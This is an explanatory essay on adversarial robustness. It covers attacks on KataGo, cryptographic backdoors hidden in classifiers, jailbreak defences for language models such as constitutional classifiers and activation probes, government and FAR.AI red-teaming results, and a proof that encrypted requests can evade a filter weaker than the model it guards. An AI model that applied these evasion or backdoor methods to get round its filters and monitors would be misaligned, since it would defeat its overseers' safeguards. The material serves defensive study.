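| Version under attack | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
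|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

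In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That was a new kind of mistake, but most of the others were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer made this point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, and doubted that the particular variation an adversary finds means much. If he is right, the repeated successes are stronger evidence that training failed to remove one weakness than that KataGo has many different ones.

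The defences made the search somewhat harder. The ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary used less than 5 per cent as much training computing as the defended program and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and further training stopped helping. The last adversary in the series did better at high visit counts, but took 26 per cent as much computing to train as the program it attacked.

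Tseng and colleagues also found that, across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them. A defender can therefore learn to resist a known attack with relatively little computing, but must first discover the attack, which takes much more. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to discover attacks might eventually let a defender train against enough of them.

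Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this sort would make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit, meaning that it would still have weaknesses but finding them would take more computation than any attacker could manage. The experiments so far have not reached that point. They also used a weaker attacker than the impossibility argument allows, since someone with the parameters could calculate gradients as well as play games.

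### A mistake that nobody can afford to find

Cryptography shows that a model can have a mistake that even an attacker with the whole model cannot find. Let N be the product of two secret prime numbers of about 308 digits each. A program could label every road sign correctly, except that it answers "speed limit" whenever the picture contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N.

People would still recognise a stop sign with the two primes printed underneath as a stop sign, so A_u is not empty. The attacker can read the rule in the program's code, so they know what a successful picture must contain and can check a candidate with one multiplication. But to make the picture, they have to find the factors of N, and no publicly known method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size on ordinary computers in any practical amount of time. A random guess of the right length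 has roughly a one in 10^307 chance of being correct.

A gradient would not help either. With the two spheres and the digit classifiers, a small change in the right direction made the wrong answer slightly more likely, so an attacker had some sign of progress. Here, two numbers whose product is almost N get the same response as two random ones. In Lowd and Meek's analysis, the spam filter that accepts only two messages defeats an attacker for the same reason, but that attacker lacks the filter's code, while the road-sign attacker has the code and still cannot use it to find the mistake.

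The only premise of the impossibility argument that fails is that the attacker has enough computing power to search. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible factor, so the protection depends on that power being limited. It also depends on factoring being hard, which mathematicians believe but have not proved, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor N quickly. The guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues proved for batches of inputs needs no such assumptions about computing.

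### Who holds the key

Whoever multiplied the two primes knows the factors and can fool the model at any time. The rule that protects the model from strangers therefore also gives the person who built it a backdoor, or hidden way in.

A more flexible backdoor would use a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The builder could have the program read a code from faint variations in a picture's pixels and give a wrong label if the code is a valid signature of the rest of the picture. The builder could then use the secret key to make the program mislabel almost any photograph by changing it imperceptibly. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key could produce such a mistake with a feasible amount of computation.

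Testing such a program from outside would not reveal the backdoor, because a tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Someone who reads the code could find and delete the backdoor if it is written plainly, but finding it in the parameters of a large neural network might be much harder. A defender who buys a model therefore cannot conclude from a failed search that no one can attack it.

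Signatures can also work for the defender. Suppose the highways authority put a signed label on every road sign, and cars checked the signature and abstained if it was invalid. A valid signature for a forged sign would exist, since some string of digits would pass the check, but an attacker without the authority's key could not compute it, even if the carmaker published the entire program.

This defence requires cooperation from whoever makes the genuine inputs. A car would have to abstain on every road sign without a signature, and a thief could still move a genuine sign, signature included, to the wrong road. The defence would not help a classifier of ordinary photographs, whose subjects carry no signatures.

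### Whether training produces such mistakes

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a rule about the factors of N. Such a rule would never apply to the training data, so it would not lower the average error that training minimises. If somebody had put one in, removing it would not lower that error either.

The mistakes that researchers have found in trained networks belong to broad patterns. On the spheres, they come from coefficients that are slightly too large or too small, or from directions that a small network does not use. In KataGo, they come from misevaluating a shape that beginners can learn to recognise. Such patterns help a search find the errors, and they often make an attack found on one model work against others.

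This evidence is subject to a selection effect, because researchers can report only the mistakes they found. If a trained network also had mistakes that no feasible search could find, they would not appear in the results, so the experiments cannot show that every mistake can be found. But an attacker needs only one mistake, so a defender who relies on mistakes being hard to find has to remove all the easy ones. The imaginary road-sign program is secure against strangers only because it labels every other picture correctly, and nobody knows how to build a classifier of photographs that does.

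## What the safeguards of language models show

Public chatbots are a test case for whether a defender can tolerate mistakes that take a lot of effort to find. Anyone with an account can send the language model almost any text, and some users work hard to get answers that the company running it forbids.

The input x is now any text, from a single question to a long conversation. The classifier f decides whether the user gets an answer. It may be the model's own training to refuse, a separate filter, or both. The oracle o is a judgement of whether the response is harmful. Refusing takes the place of abstaining, so coverage is the share of ordinary requests that get an answer. A successful jailbreak is a confident mistake, because the system gives a harmful answer when it could have refused.

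A company that runs the model on its own computers usually faces a black-box attacker. The company can count queries, close accounts and repair a filter after someone breaks it. It may also accept an A_u that is not empty. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They reason that an amateur needs help with many separate steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so one leaked answer is of little use. By this standard, a defence can succeed even if the system makes many mistakes, as long as no attacker finds a reusable way to produce them.

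### Two generations of filters

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, build their filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes example requests and answers for both kinds of topic, and software translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. The researchers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold.

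To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to seek answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in detail similar to that model's.

However, the prototype also refused too many ordinary requests. A later version for everyday use raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's public service by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent. It refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. That test was automated, so it did not show how well the later version would withstand people adapting their attacks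 to it over thousands of hours.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports another round of human attacks on a system of the same design, and this time the attackers broke it. The paper also tests a replacement, the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question, and a two-stage version that uses less compute. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The attackers tried to get answers to eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

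| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the reward programme |

The exchange classifier seems to have halved the rate of serious flaws, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally weak and flaws turned up independently, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. At these rates, an attacker would need about 53,000 queries per serious flaw against the 2025 design and about 114,000 against the newer ones. That would take many accounts if the operator limits the queries each account can make. But each flaw, once found, works on most of the questions.

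The two-stage version also proved vulnerable. The reward programme had found no universal jailbreaks for it, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's final system adds a probe, which reads the activity of neurons inside the guarded model itself. At token t the probe calculates a weighted sum of that activity, zₜ = W·ψₜ + b, where ψₜ is the list of activity levels and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A positive score means "harmful". During training, the researchers average the scores of the last M tokens:

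z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

With M = 10, one token that scores 20 and nine that score −3 average −0.7, so a single odd word does not make the whole passage count as harmful. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already done most of the computing it needs.

The final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier uses. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is the best result of the four systems, but the two-stage version also withstood the reward programme, and experts with better tools later broke it.

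### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models, often in partnership with their makers. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it tried fairly simple attacks on four language models. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reports that under these attacks every model answered between 98 and 100 per cent of the harmful questions.

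The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. For the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. The report gives success rates of 98 per cent for the first attack and 89 per cent for the second. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

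Seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,400. This would discourage a casual user, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer, but a well-funded group could easily pay it. The comparison also covers only two systems and one well-defended subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by the head of the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

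The institute attributes most of the variation in robustness to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't expect models to become robust just by becoming more capable.

Results from 2026 do not show that the time needed keeps rising. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six hours for cybersecurity are not directly comparable with the seven for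 biology.

Measuring an attack's difficulty in hours of expert time also leaves out automated work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute using software that sends a chatbot thousands of queries. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, an attack that once took an expert a day may require only computing time and accounts.

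### What a jailbreak costs

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated the cost in dollars. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. They tried all 1,500 on each of four models, with harmful requests from five fields. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in one field.

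| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower bounds, because the search never succeeded. They apply to an attacker who combines known techniques, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. An attacker who invents a new method might pay more or less.

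A person who wants dangerous instructions can get them from whichever capable model is cheapest to break, which limits what any one company's defences can achieve. If all four models could give the same help, getting it would cost about $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spent on their filters. Those filters protect the public only against misuse that requires one of the well-defended models.

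The suspension of Claude Fable 5 also shows how much depends on the definition of a break. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model in June 2026, three days after its release, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored the model on 1 July, after developing a new system for detecting jailbreaks. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models did. A narrow jailbreak may be harmless under Sharma and colleagues' standard, but this one led to a suspension of nearly three weeks.

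Companies that host their models can make attacks harder in other ways. OpenAI concedes in its document for GPT-5.6, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5.6*, that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". It therefore adds monitoring, signals from each user's account, and enforcement. Participants in a reward programme can fail thousands of times, but an ordinary attacker who does so may lose their account. Tests that leave out this risk may make an attack look easier than it would be in practice.

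### Longer reasoning before an answer

Developers can also have the model use more computing to reason about each request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers varied how much computing went into those steps and did not train the models against the attacks.

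In some tasks, the model solved arithmetic problems while the attacker controlled a passage that the model's instructions told it to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Attackers with longer passages succeeded more often, but for any fixed length, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another task, the model looked up facts on web pages containing planted commands, and in most settings longer reasoning again reduced the attacker's success rate to zero.

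A white-box attacker did better. Access to the parameters let the attacker tune part of the model's input directly, which users of a hosted model cannot do. Longer reasoning helped the defender in nearly every task, but an attacker with enough freedom to adjust the input still succeeded almost every time. The falling success rates therefore apply to an attacker whose resources stay fixed while the defender's grow.

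Longer reasoning did not help on a set of misuse requests. An automated attacker could reword each request up to 25 times, and it usually succeeded within a few tries. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a disagreement about what counts as harmful. The reworded request often asked for information that OpenAI's policy allowed, while the automated judge still compared the answer with the original, forbidden request. More computing cannot resolve this vagueness in the policy, which does not arise with the sums because everyone agrees when the attacker has won.

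The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much reasoning it was using. At each of five levels, the attackers kept trying until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
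| Share of the other levels' prompts that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the attacker's work compared with the lowest. That helps a company with a strict query limit, but almost anyone can make 23 attempts. Unlike most ways of hardening a classifier, which often make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, longer reasoning generally improves the model's ordinary answers.

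Later work found that longer reasoning helps only under some conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in smaller, openly available models. But when an attacker could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, and proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. If so, longer reasoning supplements training against attacks but cannot replace it.

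### A filter weaker than its model

Companies want filters that use much less computing power than the models they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can make a filter fail, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time, even with many computers.

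One kind of puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes. The solver receives n and another number r, and has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is

r^(2^t) mod n

If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. If the primes have hundreds of digits and t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver, as far as anyone knows, needs a billion, one after another.

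In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker gives them to a program that writes innocent prompts, using random digits to choose its words, so the resulting prompt looks innocent too. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it blocks the attacker's prompts, it has to block harmless ones about as often, which would ruin its coverage.

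Secret primes hide the attack from the defender here, whereas the road-sign program in the previous section used them to hide a mistake from the attacker.

The theorem establishes that some model exists that no filter much faster than the model can protect, but not that ordinary training produces one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. A milder version of the problem is already plausible. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands messages that its weaker monitor does not.

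Giving the filter more computing power does not always solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, any filter that runs in polynomial time can fail. The proof rests on the weaker assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attack requires a model built to cooperate with the attacker, like the backdoored classifier whose builder keeps the key.

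Ball and colleagues also consider filters that read the model's answers. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The filter cannot consult the standard, which represents what happens when someone acts on the answer. Because they choose the standard to suit the hidden messages, the proof has little bearing on harm that a reader can recognise on the page. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to judge.

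The theorem leaves a defender two options. One is a filter as powerful as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model, and who would check the filter. The other is to examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. The model in the proof has to decrypt the request before it can act on it, so the request might be visible in that activity even though it is encrypted in the prompt. Nobody has shown that a probe would reliably find it, but the proof does not rule this out.

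### When the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without a query limit, test prompts offline and change the model itself. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and a user can switch off any separate filter. The developer cannot repair copies that other people already have.

An attacker with a published model can do more than the impossibility argument assumes. The attacker can replace f with a version that never refuses, instead of searching for f's mistakes. Even a refusal policy that made no mistakes would therefore not protect the model.

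Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. They also tend to have less built-in resistance to outsiders. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which attackers hid instructions in material a model was processing. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. The attackers did not alter either model, so the difference came from how the developers had built them.

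A developer who wants to publish a model safely may have to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. The institute cites early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact. It says nobody yet knows how precise or effective this is in practice. An attacker who has the missing material could also try to train the model on it.

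The institute expects safeguards on the most capable hosted models to delay misuse, giving governments and others time to prepare. In its 2025 report, it cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds and refusals remain easy to remove from open models, even an unbreakable filter on a closed model would keep a new capability from determined attackers for less than a year.
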